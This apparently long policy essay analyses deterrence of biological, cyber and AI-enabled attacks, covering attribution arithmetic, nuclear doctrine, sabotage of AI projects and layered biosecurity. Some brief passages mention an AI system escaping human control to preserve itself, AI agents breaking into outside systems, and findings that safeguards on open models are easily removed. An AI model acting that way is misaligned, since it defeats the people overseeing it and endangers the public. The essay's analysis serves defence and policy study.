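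Defenders can still have good reason to invest in attribution despite these results. In the model, fewer false alarms always help, and so does noticing more attacks if the defender can tell who carried them out. The harmful effects depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is, so an improvement that stays secret can only help. The model shows what can happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens. Its most useful lesson is probably that a government should ask what attackers will do once they learn of its new capability.

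### Unclear lines and awkward responses

A threat also loses force if the attacker thinks it can stay below the level that would trigger a response, which lowers r in the formula. Suppose attribution is back at 90%, but the attacker has chosen an operation so ambiguous that it expects retaliation only 40% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, so the attack is worthwhile for the attacker. An attacker could also split a large campaign into many small operations, none of which seems worth a war.

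Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie. An attack on a data centre might count as sabotage of a business or as an attack on the armed forces, depending on what the computers were doing. It is also unclear whether AI companies and their scientists would be legitimate targets in a war. The paper adds that governments might go to war more readily if machines did most of the fighting, because they would expect fewer of their own people to die.

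Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can't lawfully answer a biological attack with biological weapons. They would have to use sanctions, a cyberattack or military force, and there is no accepted way to compare a thousand deaths from disease with a bombed port. Governments have nevertheless started to answer threats in one domain with action in another. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state answered a cyber threat directly with military force.

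A wide range of responses lets a defender always choose a proportionate one, but Baliga and colleagues find that it can also weaken deterrence. A defender unsure of who is guilty is tempted to choose a weaker response, since it does less harm if the accusation is wrong. Attackers know this, so they expect the weak response in cases where they would once have feared the strong one. If the weaker response inflicts a loss of 40 on the attacker instead of 100, the baseline penalty falls from 72 to 29. A defender might do better by ruling out weak responses in advance, though an elected government seems unlikely to promise that.

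Baliga and colleagues also study what a defender should do if it can commit to a policy in advance, for example by publishing a military doctrine. It should generally commit to more retaliation than it would choose after an attack, when retaliating can no longer deter that attack. After particularly ambiguous attacks, however, the best policy may be to retaliate less. The defender should direct the extra threats mainly at adversaries who are easy to identify or sensitive to punishment, who may not be the most hostile. Baliga and colleagues use this argument to criticise the Pentagon's 2018 decision to focus its cyber strategy on China and Russia. If smaller attackers feel safe and become more active, there are more suspects for each attack, and those by China and Russia become harder to attribute.

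### Attackers with nothing to lose, and accidents

Retaliation requires a target. A state has cities, an army and trade, but a small group may have only a rented building in a country whose government doesn't know it exists. If the largest penalty anyone can impose on the group is 10 on the scale used here, it faces a penalty of only 10 even when attribution and retaliation are certain. Police can be more effective than armies in such cases, and the prospect of prison probably deters criminals who want to survive and enjoy their profits. It would not have deterred the apocalyptic group in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's pandemic exercise.

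A government can also threaten the state where a group is based. This works if that state knows about the group and could stop it. Otherwise, retaliation punishes people for something they couldn't prevent. States also differ in how much they have to lose. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States partly because it has no large technology sector for a cyberattack to disrupt.

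Generous and colleagues say they have found no satisfactory answer to the threat from very small groups with very powerful tools. In November 2025, they thought AI did not yet seem to let such groups seriously threaten society's survival. AI models have improved since, but no group is known to have carried out an attack on anything like that scale.

Threats cannot deter accidents or natural outbreaks, which also make deliberate attacks harder to deter. Suppose that for every unusual outbreak caused by an attack, 20 are natural or accidental, and that a forensic test correctly flags 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the other outbreaks. Out of 21 outbreaks, the test will flag on average 0.9 attacks and 2 others, so a flagged outbreak has only a 31% chance of being an attack. Even with a test this accurate, a defender who retaliated after every flagged outbreak would be retaliating when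 there had been no attack more than two-thirds of the time. Far fewer natural or accidental events can be mistaken for missile launches, which is one reason nuclear deterrence is a poor model for deterring biological attacks.

Generous and colleagues also discuss an AI system that has escaped human control and acts to preserve itself. They doubt that economic sanctions, legal liability or even force would reliably influence it, though they think such a system is unlikely in the near term. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 are not examples, because their operators could switch them off.

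### Nuclear threats against biological attack

If poor attribution makes the expected penalty too small, a state can threaten a much harsher one. *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as reserving the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks of strategic importance. Britain's 2021 policy explicitly mentions chemical and biological capabilities, and emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact.

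In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". The first Trump administration kept that phrase in 2018 but added that such circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", among them attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that this restated existing policy with one more sentence, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the change unprecedented.

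In 2022 the Biden administration said it wanted to move towards declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. It never made that declaration, and *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) notes that the administration's own review also allowed for nuclear use in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he had no plans for another formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed in August that the policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). He and Colby were previewing a separate strategy review, which will recommend more options for limited nuclear use.

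The 2018 review also included a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association says this promise is identical to the one from 2010. Taken at face value, it limits the threat to nuclear-armed states and countries that Washington accuses of breaking the treaty.

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary in 2018, defended the new wording as "stabilizing" (reported in *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018)). The argument for such ambiguity is that a state could plan a devastating attack with disease or computers if it felt safe from nuclear weapons as long as it didn't use any itself. A vague line leaves that state unsure which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Unlike a firm promise, it also leaves the president free not to respond. Baliga and colleagues provide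 some support for this, because in their model a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence. They note that the model leaves out an important objection, the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

By this formula, nuclear threats add most to deterrence where attribution is already good. Suppose the harm to the attacker from nuclear retaliation, C, is 1,000. If attribution is 90% after an open attack, even a 10% chance, r, that the president would retaliate gives an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 90, which is enough to deter. After a disguised attack, attribution might be 30%. A president who is that unsure is also less likely to use nuclear weapons, so r might fall to 5%, and the penalty would then be 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15. Because C is so large, even a 1% chance of retaliation against an innocent state would reduce the deterrent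 effect by another 10.

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank that takes no formal positions, Siegmann objects to threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks. Siegmann argues that such attacks are too hard to attribute, which makes deterrence by punishment "inapplicable", and that extending nuclear threats to disease would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. An undated commentary published by the network goes further and argues that vague threats make nuclear war more likely, because they lower the threshold for use and dilute the weapons' deterrent value.

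Calling deterrence "inapplicable" seems too strong. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation might well deter a leader, and a state that attacks can't count on staying anonymous. Siegmann also calls the record of such threats questionable because governments keep accusing one another of having biological weapons programmes. But accusations about programmes don't show that the threats failed to prevent attacks. Many accusations and no known large attack are what one would expect if deterrence worked, or if nobody wanted to use the weapons.

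The objection about the taboo is harder to answer. Any benefit from the threat would come from deterring a kind of attack that has never happened, while the harm would be to a norm that matters in every nuclear crisis. Nobody can measure either, so the disagreement is likely to last. The disagreement would matter less if a government could make its accusations more convincing. Siegmann suggests doing this through the formal consultations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention can call when they suspect a breach. The accuser would publish its questions beforehand, rely on openly available evidence where possible and bring in independent experts. The consultations carry no penalties, but they could help an accuser win the support it needs to act.

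### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists want to extend deterrence to the development of AI. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that a state with AI far beyond anyone else's could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move on to open attacks if those failed, and eventually to physical strikes on data centres.

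Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. They want states to make it stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and accepting some inspection of one another's projects.

The attraction is easiest to see from the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. They use these to describe how supporters of an AI race see the world, and only the order of the numbers matters:

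| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3. Suppose a state that races alone can expect sabotage, which reduces its payoff from 4 to 1. Racing alone is now worse than mutual restraint. The state that holds back also has less reason to fear ending up with 0, because it has a way to stop its rival without joining the race.

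Critics doubt that sabotage would stay limited. A state that loses a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may retaliate, and the attack might also disable computers that its banks or army use. Generous and colleagues ask how much such an attack would escalate a conflict but have no answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as one of the catastrophic risks of AI, since a state that expects its rival's AI to dominate it completely has a reason to fight first. The comparison with the Cold War is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, which undermines strategic stability by rewarding whoever acts early.

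False accusations also weaken threats of retaliation. Training a model to design medicines requires many of the same computers as training one for military use, so a government might not believe a rival that says its model is for medicine. If states often sabotage harmless projects, there is less to gain by keeping a project harmless.

The threat may also weaken over time. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a state could spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Better methods may also reduce the number of computers needed. Suppose a project costs 30 and has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so its expected value is 50 − 30 = 20. If rivals have a 60% chance of finding and stopping it, the expected value falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 30 = −10, and the state gives up. If better concealment reduces the rivals' chance to 20%, the expected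 value rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 10, and the project is worthwhile again. Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay, because the engineers keep their knowledge and copies of a finished model are easy to store elsewhere.

A defender of the idea can reply that a delay is useful if the two sides spend it negotiating, and that the threat doesn't need to work every time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race and prefer cooperation, but they accept that carefully designed deterrence might help prevent one. On balance, the proposal is more convincing as a warning to governments that a secret bid for dominance would be dangerous than as a plan for keeping the peace over decades.

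### The defence of punishment

The attribution problem is worst when an attacker strikes once and then vanishes. A state can't vanish, and states that use covert attacks tend to use them repeatedly. If each attack has an independent 30% chance of being correctly attributed, a state that carries out five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being exposed at least once, and exposure in one case often helps investigators solve the others. A government can also wait to respond, since the attacking state will still be there, and a late penalty has some deterrent effect, though less than a prompt one. The United States charged Russian officers over NotPetya more than three years after the attack.

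The false-flag operations described above support this point, since we know about them only because they failed. American officials identified Russia as the country that had posed as North Korea in the Winter Olympics operation. They also concluded that the "lone Romanian hacker" who claimed to have broken into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016 was a front for Russian intelligence. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can count the deceptions that worked. But an attacker planning a new one doesn't know that number either, and has to worry about being exposed.

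Governments also have evidence from outside the laboratory. Suppose that five states could have made a pathogen and forensic tests can't tell them apart, so each has a 20% chance of being guilty. An intelligence agency then intercepts a message that is 20 times as likely to exist if one particular state is guilty as if it is innocent. The chance that this state is guilty rises to 20/24, or 83%. A defector's testimony or an otherwise unexplained payment could provide similar evidence. A crisis between two countries also narrows the list of suspects before any laboratory testing, though it can mislead, as it did when the Pentagon blamed Iraq in 1998.

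Intelligence of this kind requires people who understand the weapons. War on the Rocks, an American national security outlet, reports that the Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or close several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction. Such cuts make attacks harder to attribute, but unlike a disease's incubation period, they are a policy choice that a government could reverse.

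Retaliation also becomes more likely as attacks get larger. A government may let a small intrusion pass, but it would put every agency to work on an attack that killed a million people, and its allies would be much readier to help. Suppose a larger attack would gain the attacker 200 and has a 50% chance of success, for an expected gain of 100. If attribution is only 60% likely, but retaliation is then 95% certain and inflicts a loss of 300, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.95 × 300 = 171. The penalty exceeds the gain, even though attribution is slightly less likely than in the original example, where the threat failed. Threats of punishment could therefore be fairly reliable against catastrophic attacks even if they are unreliable against minor sabotage.

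The historical record is consistent with this. Since 1945, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and none is known to have carried out a biological attack that killed people on a massive scale. States have often carried out cyberattacks, but the direct effects have been far smaller than those of a conventional war between major powers. Even the European Leadership Network commentary that opposes using nuclear threats to deter other dangers grants that nuclear deterrence contributed "at least to some extent" to the absence of war between great powers.

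It is hard to say how much threats of retaliation have helped prevent nuclear and biological attacks. NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025), from the Pentagon's National Defense University, attributes the 80 years without nuclear use to agreements, institutions, rules and a taboo. The European Leadership Network commentary adds considerable luck. For biological attacks, fear of blowback and the lack of an obvious military use explain restraint at least as plausibly as fear of retaliation does. These explanations can all be partly true, since a leader may decide against an attack for several reasons at once.

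Generous and colleagues are pessimistic about several kinds of deterrence, but they think the threat of punishment could survive even an AI breakthrough that disabled part of the American arsenal. They propose preparing many different ways of striking back, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They accept that this could start an arms race. The conditions for one already exist, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 and China's arsenal is growing. Most of the 80 years of restraint come from a period with two major nuclear powers, and *Strategic Assessment 2025* warns that rivalry among three raises the risk of both an arms race and instability in a crisis.

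## Making attacks fail: defence, detection and recovery

When attribution was only 30% likely in the earlier example, the attacker expected a penalty of 24 and a gain of 50, so the threat of retaliation failed. A defender who can't raise the penalty can still reduce the gain. If better defences cut the attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected gain becomes

0.2 × 100 = 20

and deterrence holds again, even though the defender is no better at working out who is responsible. This is why denial is the main reply to weak attribution.

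The example still relies partly on punishment, because the attacker expects to gain 20 and holds back only because a penalty of 24 remains. To deter the small group that could lose at most 10, the chance of success would have to fall below 10%. Some attackers will try whatever the odds, but denial still makes their attacks more likely to fail.

Defences can also reduce B, the benefit of a successful attack. An enemy who wants to paralyse a country gains less if its hospitals and ports are working again within days. If a defender could cut the chance of success only to 0.3, but quick recovery lowered the benefit from 100 to 70, the expected gain would be 21, still below 24. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a strategy of that name for biological threats.

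These measures deter an attack only if the attacker knows about them. A secret vaccine stockpile would save lives after an attack but do nothing to discourage one. Governments therefore have a reason to advertise their defences, but too much detail would show an attacker where the gaps are.

Denial also helps with accidents and natural outbreaks, which nobody can deter. The earlier outbreak began with ten cases and grew 2.5-fold every five days. If the authorities detect it and, from day 15, use isolation and other measures to cut the average number of people each case infects to 0.8, it ends after about 880 cases. If they start on day 30, it ends after about 13,800. The benefit is the same whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so money spent on detection isn't wasted if no attack ever comes.

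### American policy on biological attack

War on the Rocks says denial has been in the background of American efforts against biological weapons for decades, although no government ever formally set it out. It argues that the Pentagon should make large biological attacks "so ineffective as to be futile", and cites the COVID-19 response as evidence that the components exist. The vaccines support this, but millions of people still died, and an attacker who wanted mass casualties would probably not consider that outcome futile.

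The fullest recent study of the subject is *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, sponsored it. The researchers reviewed the history of American policy, interviewed specialists and held two workshops with officials and other experts in the winter and spring of 2025. The study is dated August 2025, but the university released it in March 2026.

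The study finds that American policy relies more on denial than on punishment, and that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological attack. It recommends developing one across the whole government, because the Pentagon can't do the job alone, and using the Pentagon's deterrence framework to look for gaps. It also criticises the government for failing to communicate the strategy it has, which is a serious weakness because attackers can't take an unexplained policy into account.

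Interviews and workshops are a reasonable way to learn how a government works, but they are much less informative about what would deter a foreign leader, because the participants were on the defending side.

The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, came to a similar view in a workshop summary (CGSR, 2026). It says that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available, but that nobody has combined them into one system. It also expects attackers to act covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central.

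DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that denial alone is not enough. Their paper extends the National Defense University's study, which DiEuliis co-wrote. They object mainly that denial is reactive. No detection system can guarantee early warning of a new agent, and an army or a society may already be in trouble before medicines can be developed, made and distributed. Cheaper biotechnology also increases the number of possible attackers beyond what defences alone can manage.

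They would add "disruption" and "diminishment". Disruption means interfering with a weapons programme while it is under way, for example by seizing materials, imposing sanctions or attacking its computers. Diminishment means wearing down a rival's capacity over years by restricting its access to equipment, investment and expertise. They also want clear policies for responding to an attack.

This disagreement is partly about words. DiEuliis and Giordano use "denial" mostly for what a defender does after a release. In the broader sense used here, denial also includes stopping someone from buying materials, because that lowers the chance of success. But protecting oneself differs from acting against a particular rival. A vaccine works even if the attacker is unknown, whereas sanctions or sabotage require the defender to identify a hidden weapons programme first. Disruption therefore raises the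 attribution problem earlier, when there is less evidence. DiEuliis and Giordano accept that disruption could also drive a programme further into hiding or hold back useful research.

### RAND's nine layers

The research organisation RAND (2026) published a more detailed plan in August 2026 for defending against very large attacks made possible by AI. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, accepts a description of these attacks as at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Ten times the recorded deaths from COVID-19 would be 70 million, about 0.9% of the world's population.

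Guerra and her colleagues traced the steps from a first idea to a finished weapon, considered how far different attackers could get at each step, and asked what would get in their way. They settled on nine measures:

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they involve | Whom they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for openly available models, controlled access to sensitive systems | Individuals with little money or expertise |
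| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | The same individuals |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring how people use AI models, sharing warning signs between companies and governments | Determined groups that get around the restrictions |
| Deter | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response to an outbreak | Well-funded groups and states |

The last column shows where each kind of measure should matter most, though none would necessarily stop everyone in that category.

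Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints the main findings of RAND's strategy, says that states and other well-resourced groups "might be immune to access controls". A state with its own biologists, laboratories and suppliers doesn't have to ask a chatbot for advice or persuade a company to sell it anything. The strategy therefore tries to convince such attackers that an attack would gain them little and that they would probably get caught.

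Access controls have limits even against individuals. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team tested openly available AI models about as capable as the leading commercial ones and found their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step in the long process of mounting an attack, which is the main reason for having further layers of defence.

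Sharing information between companies may help detect an attacker who looks harmless to each of them alone. Somebody who asks one AI model unusual questions and places an odd order with one supplier might be a researcher. The pattern looks much worse if a second supplier has turned down a related order, but no single company sees all of this. Most odd patterns will belong to innocent scientists, so the earlier arithmetic about false alarms applies here too, although a phone call to a laboratory does far less damage than a mistaken retaliation.

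RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build, and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The current state of American defences suggests that this is a significant problem. A Belfer Center report describes safeguards on the leading AI models as mostly voluntary, screening of DNA orders as not binding on the whole market, and outbreak detection as too slow to anticipate threats. Nobody has tested the nine measures together, so RAND's claim that they could meaningfully lower the risk is a judgement.

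### Patches and vaccines

A software company can fix a newly discovered flaw with an update, called a patch. The biological equivalent would be a vaccine. Both make an attack less likely to work, but the delays come at different stages.

On 14 March 2017, 59 days before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack used. The hospitals that suffered infections had not installed it. COVID-19 vaccines were developed only after the outbreak had begun. Moderna designed its vaccine almost at once, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In cyber defence people often fail to use a fix they already have, while in biology they may urgently need one that doesn't exist yet.

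More investment on both sides may also favour cyber defenders eventually. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* argues that in simple models of software attacks, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. To see how, suppose a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

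| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

AI tools that find software flaws could make the next few years worse and later years better. At first, better tools mainly help attackers and defenders find flaws that the other side hasn't seen. Once both can find nearly all the flaws, defenders will have patched nearly all of them. The later improvement assumes that users install the patches, which the NHS did not do in 2017, and that developers don't keep adding new flaws.

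The same reasoning works badly for the human body. Scientists can understand exactly how a virus gets into a cell and still be unable to change the cell. The economics commentator Noah Smith writes in *AI biosecurity*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, that "Our bodies will never be fortresses." Better knowledge helps the defender only after somebody has turned it into a drug or vaccine and given it to millions of people. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises earlier work by a RAND team, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and can work in the open.

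*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a bioengineering researcher, is more hopeful about the near term. It argues that AI tools can't invent a virus from nothing and that attackers still need vital supplies, so the best defence would be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. If this is right, most of the work is ordinary public health, and a country could start without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

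Defenders don't always detect a cyberattack faster than a disease outbreak. A ransom demand alerts the victim of ransomware, but a quieter break-in can go unnoticed, as some of Claude's did. Computers keep records, though, so an investigator who arrives late can often reconstruct what happened, whereas a defender who notices a disease late has to trace it through people's memories and whatever samples the hospitals kept.

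The costs also fall on different people. A software company pays to write a patch once and can copy it almost for free, while its customers bear the cost of the interruption when they install it. A government usually has to pay for vaccine development, doses and perhaps factories that stand idle between emergencies. Those costs are visible every year, but the benefit may not come for decades.

A company that screens its customers carefully spends money and may lose business to one that doesn't, although the whole world benefits. This makes voluntary screening weak, and a rule that binds every supplier would remove the disadvantage. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose tamper-evident records of how people design biological sequences. They say the technology is mature. The harder problems are that nobody has the job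 of running the system, few institutions could review the records, and the burden would fall unevenly on researchers. A small university laboratory might find the paperwork much harder than a drug company would.

Restrictions can also slow down medicine. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that she favours tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Access to some human genetic records already works this way. Deciding who counts as legitimate is difficult, especially when scientists are in countries that the data's owners don't trust.

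### Defences that fail together

Layers give good protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attack has to get past three defences, each of which stops 80% of attempts. If they are independent, the chance of getting through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that all three depend on the same network, which is down 5% of the time. The chance of getting through becomes

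0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

or 5.8%, about seven times as high. A fourth defence on the same network would reduce this only to 5.2%. A fourth defence that didn't need the network would reduce it to 1.2%. Someone who simply counted the layers would miss this difference completely.

An attacker might also cause the failure instead of waiting for it. If a cyberattack could switch off the detection system before a release, the chance of success might return from 0.2 to 0.5 and the expected gain from 20 to 50, so the expected penalty of 24 would no longer deter. This is the most direct way that coupling between domains can undo deterrence by denial. But a second operation leaves more evidence, and a network failure just before an outbreak would look suspicious. If the extra evidence raised the chance of correct attribution from 30% to 65%, the expected penalty would rise to 52 and again exceed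 the expected gain.

No attacker is known to have combined the two in this way, but shared failures are common. According to Andy Greenberg's account of NotPetya, Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, and each copied its data to the others so that any of them could serve as a backup. Because these backups were barely independent of each other, NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect. The company rebuilt its network from that machine.

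Defences can themselves be a shared weakness. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including some in hospitals. The customers had sensibly installed a good security product, but so many had chosen the same one that a single mistake reached them all in the same morning.

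Biodefence may come to depend on AI in a similar way. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* presents recommendations from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers. The Commission wants investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, new medicines, attribution and the screening of DNA orders. Each of these is sensible on its own, but if they all relied on a few similar models, something one model missed would probably get past the others, and investigators might then use a related model to work out what went wrong.

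Shared assumptions can do the same damage as shared machines. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists of dangerous organisms will not be enough once new ones become easy to design, though it says this is well beyond today's AI. If ten suppliers screen against the same list, an organism missing from it could get past all of them. War on the Rocks argues more broadly that American biodefence developed around natural pathogens and could fail in several places against an enemy who had studied it. Natural diseases don't plan around defences, so a good record against them is weaker evidence than it looks that those defences would stop a deliberate attack.

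### When defence looks like attack

Defensive work can also frighten a rival. In what strategists call the security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another can't be sure the steps are defensive, and its response leaves both less safe. The problem is acute in biology because scientists often have to understand a threat before they can defend against it.

In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. They had also assembled a small production plant from equipment on the open market and grown harmless bacteria in it, to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the purpose was defensive, which is quite plausible. Yet Washington would surely have regarded the same discovery in Iraq as evidence of a weapons programme. The news came less than two months after the United States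 rejected the proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Even a defence built without hostile intent can make a state more willing to attack, because it reduces blowback, the harm the state suffers if the disease spreads back home. In the earlier example of a disguised release, the attacker expected to gain 50 and lose 16 to retaliation. If it also expected to lose 40 to blowback, the total loss of 56 would deter it. If its new vaccines and hospitals then cut that 40 to 20, the total would fall to 36, making the attack worthwhile and leaving its neighbours less protected.

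The dilemma largely disappears if the neighbours have the same defences. Their protection might cut the chance of success to 0.2 and the gain to 20, which is less than 36. Sharing vaccines and disease surveillance can therefore make everyone safer, whereas hoarding them can look threatening. But a state that shares would lose some advantage and might not want to reveal everything its detectors can find.

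AI may add to the suspicion. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) says that AI can improve detection and crisis response but also enable more sophisticated or destabilising weapons. A foreign intelligence agency that sees a rival's army buying computers and hiring biologists can't easily tell whether the work is for defence or for weapons. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about catastrophe put too much faith in speeding up defensive technology, and favours more effort on political institutions that investigate risks and maintain alliances.

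This warning is useful, but it applies much more to some defences than to others. Clean indoor air and hospitals that keep paper forms are unlikely to start an arms race. Projects are more suspicious when they involve secrecy, military control or work with dangerous agents. Governments can reduce the suspicion by declaring such projects, publishing results where it is safe and giving rivals a direct way to ask about them. By this standard, the most worrying part of DiEuliis and Giordano's proposal is disrupting other countries' programmes. A cyberattack on a suspected weapons laboratory that turned out to be making vaccines would do harm and confirm the rival's fears.

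### Backups and paper

An independent backup keeps working when the main system fails, because it uses a different power supply, network, supplier or method. Manual fallback is the extreme case, in which people work without computers, as they did in the Romanian hospitals. This makes a network failure less likely to harm patients.

Working on paper can replace only some of a hospital's computer systems. A nurse can write down a temperature, but nobody can give modern radiotherapy or read a virus's genome by hand. Manual work is also slower, so a hospital that relies on it will see fewer patients, just when a pandemic may be bringing in more.

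Physical protection is a different kind of backup. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to protect civilians against biological threats that would be especially hard to handle. A well-fitting mask, for example, filters an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it, and works without electricity or a vaccine. But masks have to be stockpiled, and they wear out in storage. Indoor air filters require less effort from the people they protect, but they stop working in a blackout.

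Independence costs money because it gives up the savings from sharing. A hospital that adds a second supplier loses its bulk discount, a separate network needs its own engineers, and staff can't treat patients while they practise with paper. Staff also lose old skills unless somebody pays to maintain them, as the Irish hospitals found.

There is little good evidence on what these measures would cost, but a rough example suggests that hospitals will buy too little protection. Suppose an American hospital has the 0.6% yearly chance of a ransomware attack mentioned earlier, an attack would cost it $10 million, and a backup would prevent the whole loss. The backup is then worth $60,000 a year to the hospital, which would reasonably refuse to buy it for $100,000 a year. But an attack also harms patients at neighbouring hospitals. If that harm amounts to another $10 million, the backup is worth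 $120,000 a year to everyone together, which is more than its price. A government could pay the difference or require every hospital to have a backup.

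## How a crisis spreads and escalates

A hospital with a good backup can keep treating patients while its network is down, but the government still has to work out why the network failed. Normally it can wait for the investigators, but if a rival's fleet is gathering offshore, ministers may feel they have to respond before they know the cause, and their response could do far more harm than the original failure.

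The Federation of American Scientists describes four mechanisms by which AI-enabled military systems could worsen such a crisis: misinterpretation, shortened decision time, escalation from one domain to another, and irreversible actions. Most of these mechanisms apply equally to a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. The Federation relies on reasoning and a few historical examples, so its account explains how a crisis could escalate but not how often one would.

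### Four ways a crisis gets worse

Misinterpretation means mistaking a fault or a limited attack for something worse. Tension makes this more likely even if the evidence stays the same. Suppose a warning system flags 90% of real attacks and 2% of harmless events. If only one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real attack, a flagged event has about a 4% chance of being one. In a crisis, officials might believe that one in ten is real, which would raise their estimate for a flagged event to 83%. If their fear was exaggerated to begin with, they will be too confident that the flagged event is an attack.

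AI can add to the confusion because analysts often can't see how a model reached its answer, so they may mistake a fault for an enemy's deception. The other side might also mistake the results of a malfunction for a deliberate signal and respond, and the first side then has to interpret that response.

The Federation considers shortened decision time the most important of the four mechanisms. In the example, if officials believed the flag, they would be wrong one time in six, even if their estimate of one in ten was right. A second, independent check that confirmed 90% of real attacks and only 10% of the false alarms would reduce this to about one time in 46. But if the check takes an hour and the missiles might arrive in 20 minutes, leaders may have to decide without it. Faster analysis could leave more time for checking, but it could also lead people to expect faster decisions. The Federation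 expects smaller groups to make the decisions, and expects some people to trust the machine too much and others to ignore it because it has been wrong before.

A crisis can also move between domains. The Federation describes three ways this can happen. A conventional attack can damage something that nuclear forces need, a cyberattack on infrastructure can provoke a military strike, or false information can change how leaders understand events in either domain.

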